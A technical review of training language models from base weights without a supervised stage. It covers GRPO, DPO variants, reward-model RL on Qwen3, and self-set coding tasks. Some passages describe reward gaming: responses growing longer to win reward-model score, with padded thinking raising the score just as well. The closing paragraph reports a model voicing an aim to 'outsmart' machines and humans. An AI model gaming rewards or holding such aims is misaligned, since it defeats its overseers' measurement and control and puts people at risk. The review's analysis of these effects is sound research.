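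The difficulty of the questions has to match the base model's ability more closely than it would after a warm start, which can first raise the model to the level of the questions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested the effect of difficulty with three sets of about 8,000 problems. The easy set combined GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with the lowest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The medium set used MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set levels 3 to 5. Mistral-7B did worse as the questions got harder, and on the hard set it collapsed, writing longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did worse as the questions got easier, and on the easy set its responses became shorter. Both results are consistent with a model learning only from questions that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

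### From rewards to advantages

GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a base model writes eight responses to one question. Two are correct and use the required format, three are wrong but use it, one is correct without it, and two are wrong without it. If the checker can read an answer whether or not it is in the required format, the rewards under R1-Zero's rule are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the best two responses each get an advantage of 1/0.71, or about 1.41. The table compares this with a reward for correctness alone and with a rule that gives −1 to any response in the wrong format.

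| Response | Number | Accuracy plus format | Correctness only | −1 for wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 2 | +1.41 | +1.29 | +1.44 |
| Wrong, right format | 3 | 0 | −0.77 | +0.16 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −1.12 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 2 | −1.41 | −0.77 | −1.12 |

The last column shows that training makes a correct but badly formatted solution less likely and well-formatted wrong ones slightly more likely. This matters little after a warm start, when almost every response has the right format. In a cold start, it can suppress much of the model's correct reasoning in the first few updates.

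*SimpleRL-Zoo* tests this penalty. Llama-3.1-8B, which had trouble with the format, soon wrote much longer responses without getting more answers right, and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but it also lost accuracy later in training, and its reasoning became shorter. The main runs therefore rewarded only correctness. R1-Zero's rule is gentler because it never ranks a well-formatted wrong answer above a badly formatted correct one, provided that the checker can read both. If the checker only looks inside the tags, a correct answer outside them earns nothing and ranks below a well-formatted wrong one.

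Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves. If one of 16 responses succeeds, its advantage is 0.94 without the division and 3.9 with it. If eight succeed, each gets 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. The division therefore about doubles the weight of the rare success relative to a common one. That could be useful early in a cold start, when the model learns mostly from rare successes. Their main experiment removed this division together with another term, so it doesn't show whether the extra weight helps or hurts.

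### The update

To change the weights, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The two probabilities differ because the weights change several times before the model writes new responses; in R1-Zero's training, they had changed 15 times by the last of the 16 batches.

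Clipping limits how far any one set of samples can move the model. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, training stops pushing up a token from a good response once its probability has grown by a fifth. A token at 50% can reach 60% before that happens, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. Without SFT to raise rare tokens by imitation, a cold start has to raise them within this limit, so several recipes loosen it. DeepSeek used $\varepsilon=10$ in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 and warned that a low value discards the gradient for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

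Tang and colleagues use a method that caps $\rho$ at 5 but never discards a token's gradient. On their smaller model, they compared it with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper limit. Their method learned fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but the faster methods were also less stable.

Even when the upper limit is raised, training mostly selects among tokens that already had a reasonable probability in the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions in a response where the trained and base models differ most. With DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens at those positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. With the SimpleRL recipe, almost none did. Raising the upper limit did substantially increase the share of these low-probability tokens.

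Favouring rare tokens also magnifies a numerical problem. The program that generates responses and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In *Ring-Zero*, a run that did not correct for this difference collapsed within about 800 steps. A filter on extreme ratios delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Training stayed stable when Tang and colleagues computed $\rho$ by dividing the training program's probability by the generating program's, so the ratio reflected the actual mismatch. They also used higher numerical precision in the two parts of the network most sensitive to rounding.

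### The length bias

Liu and colleagues show that the factor $1/|o_i|$ in the objective favours long wrong answers. In the worked example, the two worst responses each had an advantage of −1.41. If one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, the advantage per token is −0.0028 for the first and −0.00028 for the second, so the longer wrong answer gets a lighter penalty per token. Among correct responses, the same factor favours short ones.

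Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length. It also drops the standard deviation, which leaves

$$A_i=R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)$$

As the reward rose, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew longer under both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. When the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer only under ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was similar, but wrong answers on the test questions were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO, then reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

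In a result that seems to contradict this, Tang and colleagues found that dividing by each response's length kept their model's responses at a steady length, while summing over all tokens made them grow. Both results are possible because the division pushes the lengths of correct and wrong responses in opposite directions. Its overall effect depends on how many of each there are and whether longer attempts succeed more often. If they do, even an unbiased method will lengthen responses, because longer responses earn more reward. Tang and colleagues want this growth at first, because base models tend to write short answers, and they restore the division in a later stage. A developer can see which effect dominates by tracking the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately.

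Length is a poor measure of reasoning. When Tang and colleagues doubled the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, responses became nearly twice as long for a marginal gain in reward. They also became longer on questions the model already answered correctly on the first try. Responses can also get shorter for good reasons. In a blog post about a cold start on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that responses got shorter at first, because the model stopped mixing program code into its solutions, and then started to get longer.

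### The penalty and the reference model

R1-Zero had a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but a very weak one, with $\beta=0.001$. For each response, GRPO estimates the divergence as

$$r-\log r-1,\qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}$$

For a response that has become a thousand times as probable as under the reference model, this comes to 5.9, so the penalty is about 0.006, against a reward of up to 2. A penalty this small hardly limits how far the model can move from the reference model over training, though it can still steady individual updates.

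DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Staying near the reference makes some sense after a warm start, because that model already answers questions. A cold-start reference may continue the question instead, and the better the training works, the less reason there is to stay close to it. DeepSeek says the replacement balances freedom to explore with stability over thousands of steps. It resembles the resets that Huang and colleagues analysed, except that their guarantees rely on a strong penalty between resets.

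Studies disagree on whether a cold start needs a penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left it out and still saw accuracy and response length grow in a large run. Tang and colleagues used $\beta=0.0001$, even weaker than DeepSeek's, but the reward crashed when they removed it. Other differences in the training methods probably explain the conflicting results. Tang and colleagues' method makes larger updates on rare tokens, which magnifies numerical errors. Hu and colleagues used PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial response. They found that the critic gave low values to repetitive text, which helped keep training stable.

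PPO has its own drawbacks. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that results depend heavily on $\lambda$, a setting that controls how much training relies on the critic's predictions rather than the final reward. On a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95 and nearly as well at 1, the value Hu and colleagues used.

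The divergence is worth tracking even without a penalty. In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents adjusted the settings between phases of training. In one run, the divergence jumped sixteenfold while average length grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens and accuracy stayed flat. The agents responded by making the penalty five times as strong, and validation accuracy then rose from 31.0% to 33.2%. A single run can't show that the stronger penalty caused the gain, but the jump came early enough to serve as a warning.

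### How long to train

R1-Zero's responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 afterwards. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the limit changed. Accuracy on the easier problems, levels 1 to 3 of MATH, had reached 90–95% early in training, so by then the model had little left to learn from them. Over the whole run, accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from 55% to 90% on level 5. On AIME, taking the most common of several sampled answers raised the final score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

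*Ring-Zero* starts with a much smaller limit of about 4,000 tokens and doubles it every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000. This saves computing time in a cold start because the base model writes short responses at first. A model that had already learned from long reasoning examples would hit the first limit immediately. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, and the 104-billion-parameter model scored about 71% after 5,200. Both scores come from the first stage of the recipe. Only that stage is a pure cold start, because the next one fine-tunes the base model on selected responses from the first.

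When accuracy levels off, a higher length limit may help if many responses are cut off in the middle of sensible reasoning. If the model solves most of its training questions, it needs harder ones. Tang and colleagues switched to harder questions after 2,800 steps, and the reward rose again. If responses are getting longer while accuracy stays flat, more training steps are unlikely to help.

A run can also keep improving after it has stopped finding new solutions. In *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while first-try accuracy continued to climb. The later steps made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that the trained Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points above its base model for up to 128 samples per problem, so within that limit, training did more than make existing successes more frequent.

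### Results across ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* used nearly the same settings for every model, apart from the template and the question set. The scores below are percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Questions | Template | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | Plain | 5.3 → 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Plain | 10.6 → 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | Chat | 11.3 → 29.2 |
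| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | Plain | 12.1 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | Plain | 18.5 → 36.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | Chat | 27.6 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | Chat | 37.2 → 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | Chat | 40.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | Chat | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | Chat | 45.9 → 61.9 |

Every model improved, but the averages overstate how much the weakest ones did. About two-thirds of Mistral-7B's gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 21% to 75% after training on the same kind of question. It reached only 16% on MATH-500. Many of its responses hit the length limit, and some were gibberish in a mixture of languages. Some of the gains in the table must also come from learning to answer in the given template, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

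The team used GPT-4o to label four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working through cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost no responses to about half. Checking and working through cases became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B changed little because they already showed most of these behaviours, and Mistral-7B never acquired them.

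Pretraining also affects how much a weak model can gain from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues got only a minimal gain on Llama-3.2-3B, but a much larger one after further pretraining the model on mathematical text. A developer with a weak base model can therefore avoid SFT by using further pretraining instead of a warm start.

### Whether reflection came from training

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to reconsider its own work during training. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But responses grew longer throughout training, so the model would have used more of these words even if it reflected no more often for a given length of text.

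The base model also questioned its own work before any reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's template, it did so in a fair number of responses, sometimes with the words "Aha" or "wait". It probably learned this in pretraining. DeepSeek says the model's training text contained many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate than the others.

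Counting words can also miss real changes. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that DeepSeek-Math-7B rarely used words like "wait" and "recheck" at any point in training, yet GPT-4o identified more and more checking in its answers, such as recalculating an intermediate result without announcing it. The evidence therefore supports the view that training changes behaviour in some models, but mostly by making the base model's existing habits more common. A developer can find out how much a particular run has added by labelling samples from the base model in the same way, using the template that works best for it.

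## Training on human preferences without a supervised stage

Most requests to an assistant have no correct answer to check a response against, so a developer who wants clearer explanations or better letters has to train on people's judgements of responses, or on a model's imitation of those judgements. Offline methods such as DPO train on stored pairs of responses, usually written by other models, whereas reinforcement learning trains on responses the model writes itself. This difference is one likely reason that cold starts have mostly gone badly with plain DPO and much better with reinforcement learning.

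### What DPO takes for granted

DPO starts from the penalised objective given earlier, whose ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Both responses to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Let $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response, meaning how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Putting the reward difference into the usual reward-model loss then gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

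$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Training needs no sampling. For each preference pair, the program computes the log-probability of both responses under the policy and the frozen reference model, then updates the policy.

The loss only compares the two responses with each other. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-point lead in reward corresponds to odds of $y_w$ over $y_l$ about 22,000 times those under the reference model. That is a sensible target if the reference model could plausibly have written both responses. But a base model may give both a tiny probability and favor quite different text, such as a second exam question. Changing the ratio between two very unlikely responses doesn't make either likely, and the pairs contain no example of the text the base model would produce.

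Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −150. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times(-10)-0.1\times(-50)=4$, so the loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.02, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times *less* likely than before. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which the loss does not constrain. If the model had been through SFT, these would probably be other answers to the question, but with a base model they may not be.

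The gradient suggests a further problem. If $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$, each update moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

DPO trains the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one with equal weight, so the effects on anything the two have in common tend to cancel. Both responses answer the question and stop when they have finished. The model therefore learns how good answers differ from bad ones, but learns little about answering and stopping, which SFT would have covered.

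### DPO on base Mistral-7B

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test in *ZEPHYR*, building a chat model from the base model Mistral-7B. Their preference data, UltraFeedback, has about 64,000 prompts with four model-written responses each. GPT-4 scored the responses, and the team paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random choice from the other three. For SFT, they used about 200,000 GPT-3.5-generated dialogues from UltraChat. They trained for one pass through the data at each stage in the comparison, with $\beta=0.1$ for DPO.

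| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the preferred responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, it compares answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer.

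Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". Their table doesn't fully support that, because it has no row for the base model before DPO. Their sample outputs also suggest a narrower failure. The DPO-only model was asked what place it would be in after overtaking the second runner in a race. It answered correctly, then printed empty chat-template markers repeatedly. It hadn't learned to stop, as one would expect if DPO's updates cancel on features shared by the preferred and rejected responses. Some of its low score may therefore come from the extra text after its answers.

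A second test on the same base model and preference data, in *Intuitive Fine-Tuning* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2024), had a much milder result. The base Mistral-7B scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval. DPO alone raised the score to 74.0%, SFT alone to 82.6%, and SFT followed by DPO to 91.6%. So DPO can improve a base model a good deal without SFT, though it came last of the three. On AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of the test, DPO alone and SFT alone tied at about 8.6% after adjusting for response length.

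It isn't clear why the two DPO-only results are so far apart. Hua and colleagues went through the data three times instead of once, but their batches were at least sixteen times as large, so the model received fewer updates. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run. Differences in how the two teams handled templates and end markers could also matter, given how the Zephyr model failed. Neither study tested these explanations, so the 30.8% figure may not hold for other recipes.

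### Good test scores and bad conversation

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested four preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO) on base Mistral-7B and on a version with SFT. On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO without SFT scored below the SFT model, while KTO and CPO came close to it. The results were different on the academic tests, which included GSM8K's grade-school math problems, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows each method's percentage scores, first from the base model and then after SFT.

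| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.0 / 30.6 | 51.2 / 44.8 | 63.1 / 59.9 |
| IPO | 19.9 / 31.3 | 52.3 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 59.9 |
| KTO | 42.2 / 34.7 | 53.0 / 45.9 | 62.3 / 59.5 |
| CPO | 34.2 / 27.9 | 50.0 / 45.1 | 62.6 / 59.1 |
| SFT alone | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |

Every method scored higher on these tests without SFT, except IPO on GSM8K. But the tests measure little of what an assistant has to do. TruthfulQA and MMLU check which of the listed answers the model assigns the highest probability, so it never has to write a reply or end one, and the GSM8K prompt included five worked examples. SFT may also have damaged the model, which would explain part of the advantage. Hua and colleagues measured the base model at 38.9% on GSM8K, above both the DPO and the SFT scores in the table, although they used different prompts.

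The same split between knowledge and conversation appears in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), which trained small added matrices and left the original weights alone. Each run used preferences for either helpful or harmless responses. On AlpacaEval, this time against GPT-4, base Mistral-7B won about 4% of comparisons after DPO and 7% after SFT. Mistral-7B-Instruct won more often after DPO (13–15%) than after SFT (about 8%).

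On a toxicity test where higher scores are better, DPO on harmlessness preferences raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 1.3 to 3.5 but lowered the base model's from 1.3 to −3.7. The base model's MMLU accuracy stayed at 59%, so MMLU alone would not have shown the increase in toxicity.

The paper attributes this to the strength of the starting model, but its "strong" models are the instruction-tuned ones. Its results therefore confirm that DPO works better after SFT and don't show whether a larger or better-trained *base* model would do well without it. Saeidi and colleagues' runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct fit the same pattern. DPO scored 7.51 on MT-Bench and IPO 7.60, against 7.47 for more SFT, so neither method showed the weakness it had when starting from the base model.

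### Why KTO and CPO did better

The four methods in that study differ in whether they reward a higher probability for the preferred response itself, and DPO and IPO don't. DPO rewards an ever larger gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, while IPO sets a target for that gap, which is 5 when its regularisation setting $\tau$ is 0.1. If the preferred response's log-ratio falls from 0 to −10 and the rejected one's falls from 0 to −15, the gap is 5 and the IPO loss is zero.

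KTO, which takes its name from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, needs no pairs. Each response carries a label of good or bad, and its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=1-\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-z\right),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=1-\sigma\left(z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

where $z$ is $\beta$ times the average divergence from the reference model. A good response has to rise above this common baseline, whatever happens to the bad ones. In the example with log-probabilities of −110 and −150, and taking $z$ as zero, the good response's loss has gone up from 0.5 to 0.73. The total has still fallen, from 1.0 to 0.74, so KTO doesn't rule such a drift out. But at that point the upward push on the good response is about eleven times as strong as under DPO, which has almost finished with the pair.

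CPO, or contrastive preference optimisation, drops the reference model and adds an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the example, the preference term falls by 0.67 and the imitation term rises by 10, so the total loss rises and training would reverse the drift. This explanation fits the MT-Bench results of Saeidi and colleagues, but they did not isolate the cause, for example by adding the imitation term to DPO.

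### Whether ORPO is a cold start

Developers often present ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, as a way to skip SFT. Its loss, in the form that Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, give, is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

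Here $p_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference term. Like CPO, ORPO needs no reference model, so it doesn't matter whether the base model would make a good one.

The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. If the responses in the example are 100 tokens long, the drift raises this term by 0.10 and lowers the unweighted preference term by 0.24. At $\lambda=0.25$, the value Hua and colleagues used, the total loss rises, so training discourages the drift. Above about $\lambda=0.42$, the total falls and training no longer discourages it.

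ORPO therefore has no separate SFT stage, but it does SFT on every update. By the definition used here, ORPO and CPO are better described as warm starts that run at the same time as preference training. Results from Hua and colleagues suggest that much of ORPO's gain comes from imitation. Trained from base Mistral-7B, ORPO won 85.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and SFT won 82.6%, but SFT was slightly ahead after adjustment for length, at 78.3% to 76.6%. The preference term does seem to have helped on AlpacaEval 2, where ORPO won 12.3% after the adjustment and SFT won 8.7%. KTO and DPO have no separate imitation term, so running them on a base model is a real cold start.

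The 2026 evidence is similar but adds little detail. Feng and Pilanci ran DPO and ORPO on several models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, with and without SFT. They report that DPO alone often fails to beat a large model with SFT and needs an SFT starting point to be effective, whereas ORPO depends on one much less. Their main score tables start from SFT models, so the size of the effect is unclear. In one sample output, Llama-3.1-8B gives a clear, well-organised explanation of glucose after DPO without SFT, so the method doesn't always produce a broken model. Their own method, COALA, doesn't test a cold start, because it freezes the language model and trains a small network that helps to choose among its candidate tokens.

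Skipping SFT also has less benefit here than the name "cold start" suggests, because every preference pair already contains a preferred response that the model could imitate. In experiments by Hua and colleagues, a model trained to imitate those responses, along with 60,000 from UltraChat, outperformed a model trained with DPO alone. Skipping SFT would make sense if the preferred responses were only the better of two bad ones, or if imitating them would give the model a style that the developer doesn't want.

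Developers who run DPO on a base model would benefit from plotting the log-probability of the preferred responses as well as the loss, because the loss can look excellent while the model becomes less likely to give a good answer. Accuracy on the training pairs is no substitute for this check. Tunstall and colleagues found that it reached 100% after one pass of DPO, yet further passes still improved the chat scores. Reading a few dozen complete replies, without automatic trimming, will show whether the model stops generating text.

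### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has just written. Suppose one response answers the question and stops, while another answers it and then invents a new question. If the reward model scores the first higher, training can teach the model to stop after answering. A learned reward rarely gives two responses the same score, so nearly every group of responses gives GRPO something to learn from. Whether the model learns the right thing depends on the reward model, which may have seen little text as untidy as a base model's early responses.

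Early work did not always train on demonstrations first. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2. For continuing stories in a given style, they first trained it further on books, using ordinary text prediction. For summaries, they ran reinforcement learning both from the pre-trained model and from a supervised one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic assistant that also skipped SFT on human demonstrations. The team instead began with context distillation. They put sample conversations with a helpful assistant in a prompt, then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt. This taught the model to answer users from very few examples, so it was a partial warm start.

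*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trains models to write out long reasoning before replying to ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the result. The method also works without SFT. A Llama-3.1-8B base model trained this way on only 7,000 prompts outperformed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which Meta had used more than 25 million examples. This result is especially useful because so much other cold-start evidence comes from Qwen models, which may have seen a lot of assistant-like text in pre-training. The 7,000 prompts and 25 million examples aren't directly comparable, though, because the first figure leaves out the many preference judgements used to train the reward model.

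### A general cold start on Qwen3

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), by Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, gives the fullest account of such a run. (A different Zeng and Huang wrote the blog post on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.) The Tencent team trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base for up to about 700 steps on a mixture of about 304,000 mathematics and science prompts with checkable answers and 36,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The template resembled R1-Zero's.

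A correct answer to a checkable question earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earned −1. For conversational prompts, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scored each response from −5 to 5. Responses to both kinds of prompt earned another 0.5 for the right format. Much of what SFT would have taught can come from this reward model, which is nine times the size of the smaller model and was trained to match human preferences.

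| Test | 8B from base | 8B-Instruct | 14B from base | 14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.2 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 86.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| WritingBench | 7.7 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| WildBench v2 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The cold-started models beat Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions on all four tests of chat and writing. That is a strong result for a method with no example responses, but the comparison somewhat favors the cold-started models, which think before they answer, because Zeng and colleagues ran the Instruct models with thinking mode switched off. They explain that this mode was trained on the reasoning of much larger models, and that their own models can't yet match it. They also didn't run the same recipe after SFT, so we don't know whether a warm start would have done better.

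Rewarding correct answers alone produced a fairly usable chat model. After 450 steps of training on only checkable questions, the 8B model scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard. It scored 84.8 when the training also included conversational prompts scored by a reward model, and its mathematics and science scores stayed within about a point of those from the first run.

### Longer answers for a higher score

Reward models often give higher scores to long responses. In early runs, this bias caused the model's answers to conversational prompts to grow quickly while its thinking stayed about the same length. Zeng and colleagues added a two-part penalty. The first part applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking, and grows until the difference reaches 2,048 tokens. The second applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens.

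A response with 500 tokens of thinking and a 2,000-token answer scores −0.64 on the first part of the penalty and −0.5 on the second, so with the team's weight of 2 it loses about 2.3 points. If the thinking grows to 1,500 tokens and the answer stays the same, the response loses only 1 point. The penalty thus favors longer thinking whether or not it helps. With the penalty, thinking and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than before. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as more deliberate reasoning, but length alone can't establish that, since padding the thinking section would raise the score in the same way.

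The penalty didn't control length when Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on the conversational prompts. Both the thinking and the answers became abnormally long after about 50 steps, and the team stopped training at around step 150. The model also showed little real reasoning. On the mixture, lengths rose gradually. A plausible explanation is that padding brings no reward on questions with checkable answers, which made up most of the mixture. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that base models have seen most of their worked reasoning in technical text, which makes it harder to bring out with conversational prompts.

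The run had no penalty for moving away from the reference model, although a penalty is more necessary with a learned reward than with a checkable one. In a cold start, a strong penalty would hold the policy close to a base model that may not answer questions at all. A run could instead start with a weak penalty and replace the reference model with the latest policy once that policy answers reliably. DeepSeek replaced the reference model in this way at regular intervals for R1-Zero. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this approach, so mixing in checkable questions has better support for now.

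A developer who has only conversational prompts should record thinking length and answer length separately, starting at the first step. If both jump while people see no improvement in the replies, the reward has stopped measuring quality. In this case, that happened within about the first 50 updates.

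## Using the base model's own tasks and judgements as the training signal

The Tencent team needed no example responses, but it needed questions with known answers and a reward model trained on human preferences. Other methods replace some or all of these with the base model's own output. In each round, the model writes tasks, or several responses to an existing task. The output is scored, training makes the high-scoring output more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

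The score can come from an outside checker, such as a program that runs code, from agreement among the model's own answers, or from the model acting as a judge. An outside checker requires the least of a base model, which only has to write tasks the checker can read and solve some of them. Agreement is useful only when the model's most common answer is correct. Judging requires the model to tell better responses from worse ones and to give its verdict in a usable form, which it hasn't been trained to do. Agreement and self-judgement can make a model more consistent, but they can't detect errors it makes consistently, because only the outside checker adds information about what is correct.

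### Tasks that an interpreter can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both set and solve tasks, and a Python interpreter to check them. To set a task, the model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The system discards programs that crash, import forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The remaining programs can be used in tasks where the model has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that would produce a given output. In a third kind of task, the model has to write a program that fits some sample inputs and outputs. The interpreter can check all three, so nobody has to supply questions or answers.

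The model sets its own tasks and receives a reward of $1-s$ for each one, where $s$ is the fraction of its attempts that solve the task. If $s$ is 0 or 1, it receives nothing. A task solved once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while one solved half the time gives 0.5. The model is therefore rewarded most for setting tasks it can barely solve, and not at all for setting impossible ones.

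The runs start from base models with no SFT, and their only example is a program that returns its input unchanged. They are real cold starts, although most use Qwen2.5 models, which already answer questions without a template. Each score below is the average of a coding score and a mathematics score.

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
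| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Self-made tasks seem to roughly match tasks curated by humans, which is remarkable for a method that uses none of them. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the 7B coder model beat every comparable model trained on human-curated questions, the best of which, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. From that starting point, self-made tasks reached 46.8 and the SimpleRL recipe 46.3. On Llama, SimpleRL did slightly better than self-made tasks, at 20.5.

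Learning to set tasks contributed little. Training only the solver and leaving task-setting to prompting lowered the score on Qwen2.5-7B from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice on a large supply of checkable tasks. Model size mattered more. On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving past 200 steps.

An interpreter checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama occasionally produced alarming passages in its reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

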